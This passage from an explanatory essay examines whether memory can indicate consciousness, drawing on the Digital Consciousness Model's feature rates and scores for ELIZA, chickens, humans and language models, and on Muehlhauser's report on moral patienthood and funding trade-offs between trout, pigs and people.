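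The history of temperature measurement offers some hope that a memory criterion could be shown to work. People first judged heat by touch, and thermometers had to agree with touch in clear cases. Later, different kinds of thermometer agreed with one another, and physicists could explain why. By then it was reasonable to trust a thermometer over touch, and to use one where touch was impossible.

Researchers could come to trust a memory criterion in a similar way. They would have to find a kind of memory that comes and goes with reported experience in people, along with several other measures that don't depend on memory. They would then check whether these measures also agree in monkeys, then in rats, and then in bees. If the measures kept agreeing, we would have some reason to think they track a single thing. If they disagreed in fish, we wouldn't know which one to believe. This method might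 work for animals, which didn't evolve to pass our tests, but it might not work for machines, because engineers can build a machine to pass any of them.

### What memory contributes to a score

The most detailed attempt to combine many markers is the Digital Consciousness Model, published in January 2026 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It includes 13 "stances", which are theories or looser views about what consciousness depends on. Each stance is based on some of 20 general features of a system, such as attention, learning or having a body. The model uses indicators as evidence about whether a system has those features.

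The model uses the same two rates as the invented example, under different names. A feature is more "demanding" if fewer unconscious systems have it. It gives more "support" if the ratio of its rate in conscious systems to its rate in unconscious systems is larger. When a feature is strongly undemanding and gives strong support, its presence multiplies the odds of consciousness by only 1.1, but its absence multiplies them by 0.14, as should happen with a necessary condition that nearly every system meets.

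Of the 20 features, the two that mainly cover memory are learning and "temporal integration", which means combining past experience with present input. Storage capacity isn't one of the features. The indicators include remembering what happened where and when, storing memories from one's own point of view, replaying past experiences, and trace and second-order conditioning. Unlimited associative learning isn't yet a stance of its own, but the developers mention it as one they could add.

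The model has no separate score for memory, but its published formula gives the average rates it starts from, which show how much the two features can matter.

| Stance | Feature | Rate in conscious systems | Rate in unconscious systems | Effect on the odds if present | Effect on the odds if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple valence | Learning | 80% | 25% | × 3.2 | × 0.27 |
| Integrated information | Temporal integration | 84% | 40% | × 2.1 | × 0.26 |
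| Higher-order thought | Learning | 75% | 50% | × 1.5 | × 0.5 |
| Attention schema | Temporal integration | 75% | 50% | × 1.5 | × 0.5 |

"Simple valence" is the view that evaluating things as good or bad is the best sign of consciousness, and "attention schema" is the view that consciousness comes from a model of one's own attention. The other nine stances list neither feature. For comparison, the model's strongest combination of support and demandingness multiplies the odds by 45, and the "biological analogy" stance gives that weight to similarity to living things.

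So memory contributes a moderate amount on a minority of views. The developers chose the categories behind these rates after reading the literature and consulting experts, then gave each category a number. The table is a careful and useful statement of what people think the rates are, but it can't show that they are right, because nobody observed them.

The simplest system in the published results is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and replied from a fixed script, often in the style of a psychotherapist. A computer has to store the script to run it, so it has far more memory than a switch. The combined evidence multiplied ELIZA's odds of consciousness by about 0.05. The figures were 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for the large language models of 2024. Starting from a chance of one in six, ELIZA ended up at 0.6% and humans at 85%. (A fall to 0.6% actually corresponds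 to a factor of about 0.03.)

These results are sensible, but they are a weak check on the model. Its developers filled in the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves because they thought them uncontroversial, and only two experts answered for chickens. The developers point out that modellers would normally test predictions against known cases, which nobody can do here, so they checked whether the results for familiar systems seemed plausible. Like Aaronson, they were appealing to common sense, and they would probably have revised a model that gave ELIZA a high score.

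Combining many markers also risks counting the same evidence twice. The developers borrow an example from Wittgenstein, of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Memory markers could easily duplicate each other in this way. Suppose an animal passes five memory tests, each of which would double the odds of consciousness by itself. Passing all five multiplies the odds by 32 if the tests are independent, but only doubles them if the tests all measure the same ability. The model groups related indicators under shared features, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

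*From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Shevlin co-wrote, sorts theories of consciousness by the level at which a system's organisation is supposed to matter, instead of giving a single list. The levels run from outward behaviour, through computation and internal causal structure, to the living organism and its environment. Memory looks different at each level. A latch and a chain of delays can behave alike but differ in causal structure, and neither uses what it stores to keep itself alive.

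The choice of level makes a large difference. For large language models, the paper's estimates of the chance of consciousness range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. The paper warns that this range shows how sensitive its model is to those assumptions and is not a measurement. The thermostat was an easy case, but harder cases depend on which level matters, and counting memory markers cannot settle that.

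### What rides on the answer

Misclassifying a light switch would do little harm, but people decide how to treat animals, patients and perhaps machines partly by whether they think them conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people kill trillions of animals each year for food, research and other purposes.

Luke Muehlhauser wrote his report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know which beings its grants should try to help. He asked which beings are "moral patients", beings that merit moral concern for their own sake, and looked first at consciousness because it is perhaps the most widely accepted criterion. He wasn't sure he cared whether a fish got what it wanted if it wasn't conscious, any more than he cared whether a chess computer won its games.

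He gives the example of a funder that could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people for the same money. Suppose, purely for illustration, that helping a conscious trout matters a tenth as much as helping a person, and let p be the chance that trout are conscious. Helping the trout is then worth as much as helping

10,000 × 0.1 × p = 1,000p

people. If p is 10%, that equals the 100 people. Finding the invented feature A in trout would raise the figure to 101, which hardly helps anyone decide. Finding B would raise it to 640, and finding that trout lack B would lower it to 23. A poor criterion leaves the funder where it started, while a good one could redirect the whole grant.

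If we wrongly treat something as conscious, we may spend money and effort on it that people or animals needed. If we wrongly treat something as unconscious, we may cause suffering without noticing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that the second mistake could be worse in the case of AI, because people can copy programs and run them very fast.

Muehlhauser concluded that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. He called his probabilities "made-up" and found no existing theory of consciousness satisfying. The later work on bees and flies gives some reason to be less confident in his conclusion about insects.

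His report also lists memory, learning and selective attention among the simpler abilities that some writers consider a basis for moral concern in their own right. Someone who took that view wouldn't need to show that memory goes with consciousness, but they would need to explain why a creature's memory matters if nothing it remembers ever felt like anything, and why the same concern doesn't extend to a light switch.
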